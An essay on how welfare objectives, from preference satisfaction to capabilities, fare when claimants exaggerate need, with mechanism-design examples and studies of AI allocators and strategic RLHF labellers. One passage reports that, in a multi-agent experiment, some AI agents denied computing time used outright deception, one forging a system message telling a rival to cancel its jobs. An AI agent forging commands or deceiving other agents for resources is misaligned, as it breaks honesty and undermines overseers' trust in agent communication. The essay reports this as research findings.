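# Welfare Objectives and Exaggerated Suffering: Preference Satisfaction Compared with Hedonic, Objective-List and Capability Standards

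## Welfare objectives and the people who report on their own suffering

A welfare objective is a working definition of what makes a person's life go better or worse, used to decide how to divide help among people. Hospitals, benefit agencies and home-care services all rely on one, even if nobody has written it down, and an AI system that allocates care or money would need one too. The planner is whoever divides the help, and the claimants are the people who report on their own need and whose shares are at stake. Much of what a planner knows comes from claimants' testimony, which is their own account of how they fare, including how bad the pain is, how often it wakes them and how much they dread an evening alone. Only the claimants can provide some of this information. But they usually know that reporting worse suffering or greater need brings more help, and some will exaggerate, which means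 knowingly overstating their suffering or need to receive more.

Exaggeration misleads the planner more under some definitions of welfare than others. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* does. The capability approach, which grew out of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's criticism of older measures, is a fourth option.

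### Four objectives and two honest people

A planner with a preference-satisfaction objective counts a person as better off the more that person gets what they want, and gives stronger wants more weight. Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on the standard version, a desire counts as fulfilled once the wanted thing happens, even if the person never feels anything about it. Many defenders count only informed wants, to handle cases such as someone who craves cherry pie without knowing they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. A planner can learn about wants from stated preferences, which are what people say they want, or from revealed preferences, which are what their choices show they want. These can conflict. For example, a man may tell the care service that he would give anything for help in the evenings, then turn down every evening slot that clashes with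 a football match.

A hedonic-state objective counts only how good or bad a person's experiences feel. In the simplest version, Jeremy Bentham's, an experience counts according to its intensity and duration. Robert Nozick's experience machine shows how this differs from counting preferences. The machine would give its user a flawless illusion of, say, writing a great novel. The user's experiences would be splendid, so a hedonist planner would find nothing missing, even though the user's desire to write a novel would be unfulfilled.

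An objective-list standard counts goods such as health, shelter and knowledge, whether or not the person wants them. Lists vary. The economist A. C. Pigou, quoted in Sen's *The Standard of Living* (1985), proposed a national minimum that included housing, medical care, education, food, leisure, sanitation and safety at work. The usual objection is that the standard is élitist, because a planner using it may declare that something benefits people who neither enjoy it nor want it. Some philosophers soften the view by counting a listed good only when the person also enjoys or wants it, but a planner who does that must again ask people what they enjoy and want.

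A capability objective counts what a person is able to do and be, whether or not they choose it. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being nourished, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because she has no transport and the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away. Capability also depends on more than what a person owns. Sen compares two poor people, one of whom earns and eats more but is more undernourished because of a fast metabolism and a parasitic disease.

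In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) describes a disabled person whom these objectives would treat differently. He cannot move about without costly help, but he has a jolly temperament and low aspirations, and a rainbow is enough to delight him. He feels fine and wants little that he does not have, so a planner who counts feelings or preferences sees no special claim to help, while a planner who counts health or the ability to get around does. Sen thought the person's needs still called for help, and used the case to argue for what he called basic capabilities.

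A second case separates the objectives that the first leaves together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* contrasts people who starve with people who fast: their nutritional state may be the same, but the fasters chose it. Suppose that a faster is hungry and uncomfortable and would still rather fast than eat. Looking only at mobility in the first case and food in the second, the verdicts come out like this:

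| Objective | Contented disabled person | Uncomfortable voluntary faster |
|---|---|---|
| Preference satisfaction | Well off | Well off |
| Hedonic states | Well off | Badly off |
| Objective list | Badly off | Badly off |
| Capabilities | Badly off | Well off |

Neither person has misled anyone. Planners with different objectives would disagree about the two even if they knew everything about both.

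### Theory, evidence and rule

That disagreement is about what welfare is. A planner also needs evidence for estimating each claimant's welfare and a rule for turning the estimates into shares. People often confuse the theory, the evidence and the rule, and the history of economics helps to explain why. According to Heathwood, Pigou believed that welfare consisted of states of consciousness and used desire, measured in money, as a sign of them. Later economists such as John Harsanyi dropped the states of consciousness and made a person's own preferences the ultimate criterion of what is good for that person. The data stayed much the same, but Harsanyi took them to be about welfare itself, where Pigou had treated them only as evidence of it.

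Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare cannot be preference satisfaction, because people act on false beliefs and often care about things other than themselves. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* is a recent argument for the rival view. Yet Hausman (2012), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, holds that preference satisfaction can serve as evidence of well-being whatever theory of well-being one accepts. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the conditions for this: the person must have true beliefs about the options, judge competently what is good for them, and choose with their own good in view.

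A claimant who exaggerates can meet all of these conditions. She knows what is on offer, she is right that more care would do her good, and she is acting in her own interest. Her decision to file a dramatic claim is therefore decent evidence that she would benefit from more help, but poor evidence of how much she would benefit compared with the next claimant, which a planner with a fixed budget needs to know. The conditions suit shoppers, who pay for what they pick, better than claimants, who can exaggerate without giving anything up unless somebody checks.

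Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that someone still has to show that preferences are reliable evidence of welfare. Hersch adds that Hausman's reasoning supports using life-satisfaction surveys, life expectancy or calorie intake just as well, and that these measures can lead to different policies. A planner therefore can't choose a measure from a theory of welfare alone. A hedonist planner may use an observable indicator such as a laboratory value, while a planner with an objective list may use a health questionnaire.

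A theory of welfare does not determine the rule for distributing welfare either. Sen notes that a planner can use an index of capabilities, like an index of utility, to maximise the sum, to equalise the levels or to put the worst-off first. If a disabled person gets less utility out of each unit of income than a "pleasure-wizard" does, a planner who maximises the sum will give the disabled person less income, adding to the disadvantage of the disability, while a planner who puts the worst-off first will give the disabled person more.

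Exaggerated reports of suffering distort the planner's evidence. A false report of agony does not change what agony is or the formula the planner uses to convert estimates into hours, although that formula affects how much the exaggerator gains. If everyone receives an equal share, the exaggerator gains nothing. Comparing the objectives therefore requires asking what evidence each allows the planner to use besides the claimant's word, and how well that evidence tracks the kind of welfare in question. An objective could allow plenty of other evidence that tracks the relevant kind of welfare poorly.

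### Misleading reports that are not exaggerations

Many reports mislead a planner without being dishonest. A claimant who mistakes a harmless lump for a tumour, and reports that she has one, has made a sincere error. Two people with similar pain may rate it 6 and 8 out of 10 because one of them reserves the top of the scale for pain as severe as that of kidney stones. Some people really are hard to please. Sen imagines people who need champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and beer. These tastes may be a bad reason to give them more money, but people who report them accurately are not exaggerating.

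Adaptation to hardship usually leads people to understate their suffering. Sen argues that people worn down by deprivation stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, so satisfying their modest desires does not show that they are doing well. He objects to comparing the strength of different people's desires because the comparison favours confident people, not because he thinks it impossible.

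A rough test for exaggeration is to ask what claimants would say if their answers didn't affect what they received. An exaggerator would report less suffering, while the others would report roughly the same amount. A planner can seldom run this test and usually has only the report. Even a planner who eliminated exaggeration entirely could still give too little to claimants who have adapted to hardship and ask for too little.

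### Why AI alignment settled on preferences

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and most of the field has taken "values" to mean preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this the preferentist approach and argue that it dominates both theory and practice. Preferences appeal to the field for much the same reason they appealed to economists, who found pleasures hard to measure and choices easy to record. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, well-being and values as possible targets. He sees practical advantages in revealed preferences because an AI system can observe behaviour, respond to it in real time, and draw on well-developed welfare economics.

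The mathematics is convenient too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare a model's answers and developers fit a numerical reward to their verdicts. The usual assumption, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out, is that a person picks option c with probability

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the option and β expresses how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect optimisation. Researchers apply the formula to observed behaviour, which yields revealed preferences, and to direct comparisons, which are stated ones. It allows for people who slip. As developers normally use it, it has no term for people who answer with an eye to what the answer will get them.

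Critics have focused on honest preferences. Gabriel points out that people want things that harm them, want to restrict or hurt others, and scale down their wants to fit a hard life. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are insufficient for robust alignment. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, rejects aggregated human preferences as a target altogether, arguing that even coherent preferences often drive societies toward dysfunction and collapse.

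There is less agreement on what should replace them. Gabriel sees much merit in well-being, which he takes to include health, nutrition, shelter, relationships and Sen's capabilities, but he ultimately favours fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed over 400 papers, adopted Gabriel's list of targets and also chose values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate norms that fit each system's social role.

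In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other institutions make the most direct recent case for a welfare target. They propose human flourishing as a technical target, drawing on research in which flourishing spans health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. They also want users and communities to choose their own conception of flourishing, since a system that imposed one would become paternalistic, overriding people's judgement about what is good for them in order to benefit them. This safeguard seems sensible, but it brings back the reliance on testimony, because a planner that lets people define their own flourishing has to ask them about it.

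Misreporting gets less attention in this debate, perhaps because so much of the work is about one user with one assistant. Someone who lies to their own assistant about what they want mostly gets worse service, but misreporting becomes a problem when a single system serves several people with competing claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do mention this problem. They write that optimising aggregate preferences is, among other drawbacks, "incentive incompatible", meaning that people can gain by misreporting.

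### Twelve hours of home care

In a small example, Ana, Ben and Cleo share 12 hours of home care. Their true need weights are 4, 1 and 1, and each person's benefit is their need weight times the natural logarithm of their hours. The logarithm makes each extra hour worth less than the one before, so for any claimant, going from one hour to two adds as much benefit as going from four to eight. It also makes zero hours infinitely bad, so a planner who believes all the weights are positive never leaves anyone out. This is a version of what Sen calls the pure distribution problem, dividing a fixed cake among people who each gain less from every further slice.

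The planner wants the largest possible total benefit. Writing a, b and c for the hours that go to Ana, Ben and Cleo, the total is

4 ln a + ln b + ln c, with a + b + c = 12.

A little extra time is worth 4/a per hour to Ana, 1/b to Ben and 1/c to Cleo. If these values differ, the planner can raise the total benefit by moving time to the person with the highest value. The best split therefore makes them equal, which gives Ana four times as many hours as Ben or Cleo. With truthful reports, Ana gets 8 hours and Ben and Cleo get 2 each, for a total benefit of 4 ln 8 + ln 2 + ln 2 = 9.70, compared with 8.32 if each got 4 hours.

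The same reasoning shows that, for any weights, each claimant's share of the hours equals their share of the total need. Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling all three would change nobody's hours, but changing one person's weight alone would change everyone's.

Depending on the objective, the weights could measure how strongly each person wants an hour of care, how much distress it relieves, how much it improves their health, or how much more it enables them to do. In the example, the weights are 4, 1 and 1 under all four objectives, so that any difference between them comes from the evidence. This is a simplification. The example also simplifies by assuming that the neediest claimant gains the most from an extra hour, but Sen's cases of the disabled person and the pleasure-wizard show that this is far from guaranteed.

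The planner does not know the weights. The obvious way to learn them is to ask Ana, Ben and Cleo, but each of them knows that reporting a bigger number brings more hours.

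## Why preference-satisfaction objectives reward exaggeration

Suppose Ben reports a weight of 10 instead of 1, while Ana and Cleo stay honest. The reported weights add up to 15, and Ben's is two-thirds of that, so he gets 8 of the 12 hours. Ana drops from 8 hours to 3.2, and Cleo from 2 hours to 0.8. Ben's true benefit rises by ln 8 − ln 2 = 1.39, but Ana's falls by 3.67 and Cleo's by 0.92, so the true total falls from 9.70 to 6.51. The planner's calculation doesn't reveal this loss, because the split is the best possible one under the reported weights.

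Cleo now has a good reason to copy Ben. If she also reports 10, she gets 5 hours instead of 48 minutes, and Ana, who still reports honestly, drops to 2. Ana can get back to 4 hours by reporting 10 herself.

| Reported weights (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Cleo's hours | True total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 (all honest) | 8 | 2 | 2 | 9.70 |
| 4, 10, 1 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.8 | 6.51 |
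| 4, 10, 10 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5.99 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8.32 |

Each person gets more hours by reporting a bigger number, whatever the other two report, so if the form stops at 10, all three have reason to write 10. If all three do, the reports carry no information, because the planner would have received the same three tens if Cleo had been the needy one. The planner could have split the time equally without collecting any reports.

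Ana, the neediest, loses most in every row with a dishonest report, and the total is lowest when she alone tells the truth. She also has the least room to exaggerate, since going from 4 to 10 multiplies her claim by 2.5, while Ben and Cleo can multiply theirs by ten. Exaggeration would do no harm if all three inflated their claims by the same factor, but nothing makes them do so.

### Strength of preference has no public unit

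Ben could exaggerate in the same way if the weights measured health or mobility and the planner simply took people's word for them. But strength of preference is harder to check. A nurse can watch Ana try to climb the stairs, but nobody can observe how much she wants help with them, so the planner has little to go on besides what she says.

The planner can't tell from people's choices whether one person wants something more strongly than another does. If Ben would give up two morning visits for one evening visit, the planner learns how his wants compare with each other. But Ben would make the same choices if all his utilities were multiplied by ten, so no record of his choices can show whether he wants things ten times as much as Cleo does. The planner learns even less from choices in the home-care case, since all three people would choose more hours over fewer.

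A planner can set a unit by convention, for instance by scoring each person's best outcome as 1 and their worst as 0. That stops Ben from claiming a 10, but it also assumes that Ana has no more at stake than he does, when the planner wanted to find out whether she does.

The usual model of human feedback in AI training assumes that people pick the better option more reliably the more they prefer it. Consistency therefore serves as a unit of sorts for preference strength. With a utility gap of 1 between two answers (and β set to 1), a person picks the better one about 73% of the time. With a gap of 10, they pick it practically every time. Someone who always makes the same choice therefore appears to have very strong preferences, even though that consistency is easy to fake.

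Even honest comparisons may not show how strong people's preferences are. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that two populations can choose one answer over another at the same rate and still differ in which answer gives them more welfare overall. With one comparison per person, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Asking each person for two comparisons can help under some assumptions, and so can recording how long people take to answer. A claimant who knew how the planner interpreted response times could presumably fake those as well.

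### The utility monster and the impostor

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a utility monster, a being that gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. A planner who maximises total utility would have to keep benefiting it at everyone else's expense.

If Ben's true weight were 10, he would be a small utility monster, and giving him 8 hours would be correct by the planner's own standard. It would raise the true total from 15.94, under the original split of 8, 2 and 2, to 25.22. If his true weight is 1 and he still reports 10, the same change lowers the true total from 9.70 to 6.51. With a true weight of 995, he would be owed all but 3.6 minutes of the 12 hours, and many people would think that monstrous even if his report were true.

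People who object to a genuine utility monster are objecting to the rule of maximising total satisfaction, and they can choose a different rule. But changing the rule may not stop an impostor. Under a rule that puts the worst-off first, the impostor can claim to be the worst off. A planner who distrusts all large claims will also distrust Ana, who wants care four times as strongly as her neighbours do but has no evidence except her word.

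### What strategyproofness rules out

A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The best-known result about such rules is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. It covers rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and pick one winner without using chance, where voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Any such rule that is strategyproof is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favourite.

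The theorem's conditions matter, because with only two options a majority vote is strategyproof and has no dictator. Choosing the median favourite also works if the options fall along a line, such as earlier or later visits, and each person likes times less the further they are from their favourite. Allowing chance helps only a little. Gibbard later proved that the only strategyproof rules are then random mixtures of dictatorships and of rules that never choose outside a fixed pair of options.

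The theorem doesn't cover the home-care problem, because each claimant simply wants more hours. An equal split is strategyproof there, and nobody is a dictator. But a simpler argument leads to an almost equally bleak conclusion, that under a strategyproof rule no claimant's report can change their own hours. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe strategyproof rules in terms of menus. Each person faces a menu of outcomes that depends only on what the others report, and the rule gives that person their favourite item. Ben's favourite is always the largest number of hours on his menu, whether his true weight is 1 or 10, so he gets the same hours whatever he reports. His report could still change how the planner splits the rest between Ana and Cleo.

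Likewise, a strategyproof planner that has only claimants' reports cannot give Ana more care because she reports greater need. Payments, caps and burdensome demonstrations of need can change what a person gains or loses by claiming more, and outside evidence can replace the claim. Without any of these, the planner either ignores people's accounts of their own need or rewards them for exaggerating it.

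### One dishonest labeller

AI developers face a version of this problem when they train a system on the judgements of people who disagree. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting with k labellers and no payments. Each labeller receives a fixed set of n pairs of outcomes and marks the preferred outcome in each pair. Every outcome has known features, and each labeller values it by adding up those features using personal weights. Honest labellers answer according to their weights, with some random errors, while strategic labellers answer as if they had different weights. The labellers care about the policy, which is the system's resulting behaviour, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average value across labellers.

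An example from the paper has two labellers and two features. Option A scores ½ on both features, while option B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. The first labeller cares only about the first feature, and the second labeller cares only about the second. If both answer honestly, A wins and is worth ½ to each of them. But if the first labeller pretends to hate the second feature as well, the reported total for A falls to ½ and B wins with ¾. The first labeller gains ¼, and the second goes from ½ to 0. This goes slightly beyond exaggeration, because the first labeller invents a dislike, but the incentive is the same.

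The method in that example maximises the sum of the labellers' rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method which protects the worst-off labeller can also be manipulated.

They also show how much damage a single liar can do. In their worst case, all but one of the labellers mildly prefer option A, and the remaining labeller very slightly prefers option B. Option B also has a feature that nobody cares about, such as answers that rhyme. The lone labeller pretends to care about rhyme as strongly as the model allows. This claim narrowly outweighs everyone else's honest preferences combined, so B wins, and welfare falls from close to the maximum to almost nothing.

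The example is constructed as a worst case. The lie succeeds because the other labellers' preferences are so mild that their combined strength only equals the maximum one person may claim. It would fail if several labellers felt strongly about A. But a planner could plausibly face many people with a little at stake and one person who claims to have a lot.

However, the paper proves that every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in some cases, where k is the number of labellers. The proof turns the method into a voting rule and applies the results of Gibbard and Satterthwaite. For example, each labeller might have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, while they all share a second choice worth almost 1 to everybody. The shared second choice gives a total of nearly k. A dictatorship picks one labeller's favourite, for a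 total of about 1, and choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help. A rule that only chooses between two fixed options does badly when the good compromise is a third option.

With three labellers the ceiling is a third of the best possible welfare, and with a hundred it is 1%. More data doesn't raise the ceiling, because the loss comes from the incentives. But the ceiling describes the worst case over all possible populations, and where people mostly agree, a strategyproof method may lose very little.

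### A median in place of an average

To get past the 1/k ceiling, Kleine Buening and colleagues add the assumption that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. Their method estimates every labeller's feature weights and takes the median weight for each feature. It then allows for estimation error by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

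A median resists exaggeration. If a labeller wants more of some feature and the median already points that way, the system is already doing what they want. If the median points the other way, exaggerating doesn't move it, because the labeller's report was already on the other side of it. The independence assumption matters because it rules out using a false claim about one feature to get one's way on another, as the rhyme enthusiast did.

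If the developer knew each labeller's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. With weights estimated from comparisons it is approximately so. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the most that a labeller can gain by lying is

κ · √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ is smaller the better those comparisons cover every policy that a lie might bring about. The shortfall in average welfare is at most about

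√(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only. Both terms shrink if the number of labellers grows and the number of comparisons per labeller grows faster than its square. That is a lot of comparisons.

The welfare guarantee also requires the median preference to be close to the average one. Suppose the agency must choose between early and late visits for all three clients. Ana wants early visits with a strength of 4, while Ben and Cleo each want late visits with a strength of 1. Early visits are better by 2 in total, but the median client wants late visits. Adding a thousand more people in the same proportions would not bring the median closer to the average. The proof treats labellers as random draws from one population and assumes their median will be close to their average. That assumption fails when preferences are skewed, as they are here and as needs often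 are.

Wojtowicz and colleagues take a more direct approach and count only the direction of each person's vote on each decision. They show that such voting is strategyproof. Exaggerating the strength of a preference gains nothing because the rule ignores strength. This protects the planner from a false 10, but it would also treat Ana's true 4 as equal to Ben's 1.

### The voting rule inside reward learning

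According to Halpern and colleagues, training a model on human comparisons is close to holding an election by Borda count. An option's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Given unlimited comparisons and a model that can score every response separately, standard reward learning ranks responses in order of their Borda scores.

When a reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible, a response's predicted rate of winning against random alternatives equals its actual rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted rate always rises with the response's reward, so a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward. The mathematics goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the result for human feedback.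 Real systems learn from limited data with a single model for all responses, so they follow the Borda order only roughly.

A Borda count can reward exaggeration because it treats distance in the ranking as strength of preference. Suppose five clients rank three visiting schedules, X, Y and Z, with two points for a first place and one for a second. Three rank X first, Y second and Z last. The other two rank Y first, X second and Z last. X wins with 8 points to Y's 7. But if Y's two supporters pretend that X is their least favourite, X drops to 6 points and Y wins with 7. They change the result by overstating how much they mind X, while still ranking Y first. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that people who label data under an implicit Borda count can gain by misreporting.

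### Language models that read accounts of need

A language model that allocates help may decide by reading what people write, without explicit weights or a voting rule. Whether exaggerating gets someone more help then depends on how the model responds to accounts it can't check. There is some evidence on this, most of it indirect.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. In one task, the models divided $10,000 among two, four or five claimants. The appeals differed in the claimants' names and why they needed money. For example, one tenant lost a job after months of weak sales, and another after missing shifts because of drinking.

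The cause of a person's trouble made a large difference to how much they received. Averaged across the models, people whose trouble came from outside received $469 more than people whose trouble came from their own ordinary choice, such as quitting a job. That second group received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. Adding that the person had taken steps to change, such as starting treatment, raised the amount by $795, though with a wide margin of error ($355 to $1,234). The average gap by race was much smaller, at $121 when the set-up disguised the comparison and $36 when it was obvious.

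Lukk varied the cause of need, and did not test false claims or claims of more intense suffering. Still, no appeal came with any proof, and the models moved hundreds of dollars because of a sentence or two. Someone who had never attended a treatment programme could write the same sentence. Greater capability doesn't seem to help, as the models that most closely followed human judgements of who deserves help included large ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the smallest followed them least.

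*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study of how AI agents treat one another, includes an experiment on stated intensity. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 that it had about 12 minutes left, just enough to finish its own task. Claude then received a message from another agent working on a difficult mathematical proof, and could reply or carry on with its own work. The researchers wrote five versions of the message, each expressing more distress than the last, and collected 150 decisions on each.

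| Distress in the message | Replies out of 150 | Reply rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.3% |
| Mild | 0 | 0% |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.7% |
| High | 142 | 94.7% |
| Extreme | 150 | 100% |

Almost all of the change comes between moderate and high. In the moderate message, the agent had been working for a long time and was regrouping. In the high one, it had been stuck for hours, was getting frustrated and had begun to doubt that it could finish. A separate AI rater gave both messages the same distress score, 2 out of 3. If a claimant could find a similar threshold in a system that hands out help, slightly stronger wording would make nearly all the difference to how much help they received.

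This evidence is limited. The experiment tested how one model replies to another AI agent, which differs from dividing a budget. The messages also differed in more than the feeling they expressed, because an agent that is regrouping sounds as if it is coping, while one that has been stuck for hours may need practical help. The experiment also did not compare true distress with false distress.

Other results in the same paper suggest that complaining more does not always help. In a longer test on a shared message board, the model Grok 4.3 posted 6,730 messages over 80 sessions as the struggling agent and received support in only one session. In its reasoning, at least one model on the other side treated the constant updates as a disruption. In another test, agents competed for computing time, and some that got none tried outright deception. One sent a fake system message telling its rival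 to cancel its jobs. The rivals generally saw through these tricks, but a forged command is probably easier to spot than an exaggerated account of how an agent is doing.

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested two small language models from 2024 on records of real homeless households in St. Louis, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The models ranked the households by vulnerability, using the households' own answers to intake questionnaires. When the same model ranked the same answers twice, the two rankings correlated at between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation with official vulnerability scores was close to zero.

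Newer and larger models may well be steadier. The study also didn't test false answers. The main official score it used for comparison adds up what people say about themselves, so a model's agreement with that score would not have shown that it could detect a lie. With rankings this unstable, both exaggeration and honesty would have erratic results. A household that answered truthfully could move to quite a different place in the queue just because someone ran the model again.

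## Limiting exaggeration while still counting preferences

Ben's false 10 worked because he gave up nothing by reporting it. A planner can deter such exaggeration and still count preferences by charging for large claims, rationing them or limiting the benefit they bring. The fairest version of a preference-satisfaction objective to judge is one that has such protections and counts informed preferences about the claimant's own life, rather than whatever people ask for. None of these protections requires examining the claimant's condition, but several need information about need from another source.

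### Paying for the cost to others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each person for the loss their participation causes everyone else. The planner collects reports and chooses the split with the largest reported total. To set each person's payment, the planner works out how well the others would have done without that person and subtracts how well they do under the chosen split.

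Suppose one unit of benefit is worth £10 to each of the three claimants. Without Ben, Ana and Cleo would get 9.6 and 2.4 hours, for a combined benefit of 9.92 units. If Ben reports honestly, he gets 2 hours and their combined benefit falls to 9.01 units, so he pays £9.12 for their loss. If he reports 10, he gets 8 hours, their benefit falls to 4.43 units, and he pays £54.93. The six extra hours are worth only £13.86 to him, so lying leaves him £31.95 worse off than reporting honestly.

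Any other false report would also lose him money. Because he pays for what the others lose, he does best when the group's total is as large as possible, and an honest report achieves that whatever the others report. Lecture notes from the University of Bonn contain a short proof.

VCG maximises benefit measured in money, which matches the planner's aim only if a pound matters equally to everyone. Suppose Ben is rich and a pound matters a tenth as much to him as to Cleo. He would honestly offer ten times as much for each hour, so his weight in money is 10. If Ana is poor and a pound matters four times as much to her as to Cleo, her weight falls from 4 to 1. The planner then gives Ana 1 hour, Ben 10 and Cleo 1. Even though everyone told the truth, the true benefit from care is 2.30, far lower than in any of the cases where people lied.

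Ordinary prices have the same weakness. *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity* (Weitzman, 1977) compared them with crude rationing. Prices were better at reaching the neediest when needs varied widely and incomes were fairly equal, while rationing was better when incomes were unequal or needs were similar.

Different charges would not help much. According to UBC's lecture slides *VCG*, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that if people may value the outcomes in any way, a strategyproof rule that chooses the largest reported total must use charges of essentially this form. The planner can add a rebate, as long as it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report, but people would still have to express the value of an hour in money.

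### Putting everyone on the same scale

A planner who cannot charge people could put everyone's preferences on the same scale, which gives Ana, Ben and Cleo 4 hours each whatever they claim. The true total is then higher than after Ben's lie, but Ana gets half the hours she would get if everyone reported honestly.

Some people would defend giving each person one unit of concern as equal respect. That is a reasonable principle, but a planner who adopts it gives up comparing how strongly different people want things.

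An equal scale doesn't even stop people from lying when there are several options to score. Gibbard's impossibility theorem still applies when each person's utilities add up to 1, as Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Suppose the three claimants must share one visiting schedule, and each divides one point among schedules X, Y and Z. Ben's true scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two claimants' scores total 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4. If Ben reports his true scores, Y beats X by 1.3 to 1.2. If he puts his whole point on X, X beats Y by 1.7 to 0.9, and by their true scores he gains 0.1 while the others lose 0.2 in total.

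### Spending claims from a budget

People who face many decisions can show which ones matter most to them by giving way on the rest. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, turned this into a general method. In their first example, two people choose between two options. Each prefers one option with a strength of 1 or 2, and the four combinations of option and strength are equally likely. If they face only one decision and disagree, both will claim a strength of 2, and the planner can do no better than toss a coin.

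With 40 such decisions, the planner can require each person to report each of the four possibilities exactly ten times. Anyone who reports a 2 when the truth is 1 must then report a 1 in another decision where the truth is 2. This would win them more of the decisions they care less about, so they do better by reporting as honestly as the quotas allow.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, as the number of linked decisions grows, the share of false reports shrinks towards zero. Everyone's average benefit approaches what an efficient rule would give them if all reports were honest. The method requires no payments, and even groups who coordinate their reports gain almost nothing in the long run. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) loosened one bound in the original paper, but the theorem still holds.

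The proof assumes that the decisions are independent and that the planner knows how often each person holds each preference. A home-care agency might know that every claimant has a bad week about one week in four, and allow each claimant five bad-week claims in 20 weeks. Ben would waste a claim by using it in a good week. But if his bad weeks come at random, there is a 38% chance he will have more than five and run out of claims. A claimant whose health is steadily getting worse would be even more likely to run out.

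Under the budget, the planner can also learn only whether a claimant needs more help than usual. Jackson and Sonnenschein describe their voting example as involving comparisons within one person, not between people. If Ana, Ben and Cleo have equal budgets, the agency cannot tell from their reports whether Ana's ordinary weeks are worse than Ben's bad ones. It could give her a larger budget, but it would have to learn about her need in some other way.

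Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to about 200 regional food banks in the United States, does this. Until 2005 it offered truckloads to food banks in turn and treated every pound of food as equally useful. It offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Prendergast (2017) helped design the replacement and describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*. Food banks now bid for truckloads in twice-daily auctions, using an artificial currency called shares. Each night the charity redistributes the spent shares, mainly according to the number of poor people in each area. The designers rejected real money because food banks in richer areas could have raised more of it.

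A food bank that exaggerates how much it wants cereal has to bid shares that it could have spent on something else. The auctions aren't strategyproof, because the winner pays its own bid and so gains by guessing how little it can offer. This gives food banks a reason to understate what they want, but little reason to overstate it. The charity learned from the bids that a pound of cereal was worth as much to food banks as 49 pounds of fresh produce.

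The change seems to have helped the food banks that were short of food. The food banks that Prendergast treats as worse supplied, those that mainly bought cheaper food, received 66% more of that food and 10% more of the expensive kind, partly because better-supplied food banks left shares unspent. Altmann's *Choice by Design* estimates that the auctions raised welfare by the same amount as a 32.7% increase in food would have, and that 87.9% of food banks were better off. The auctions were still running in late 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

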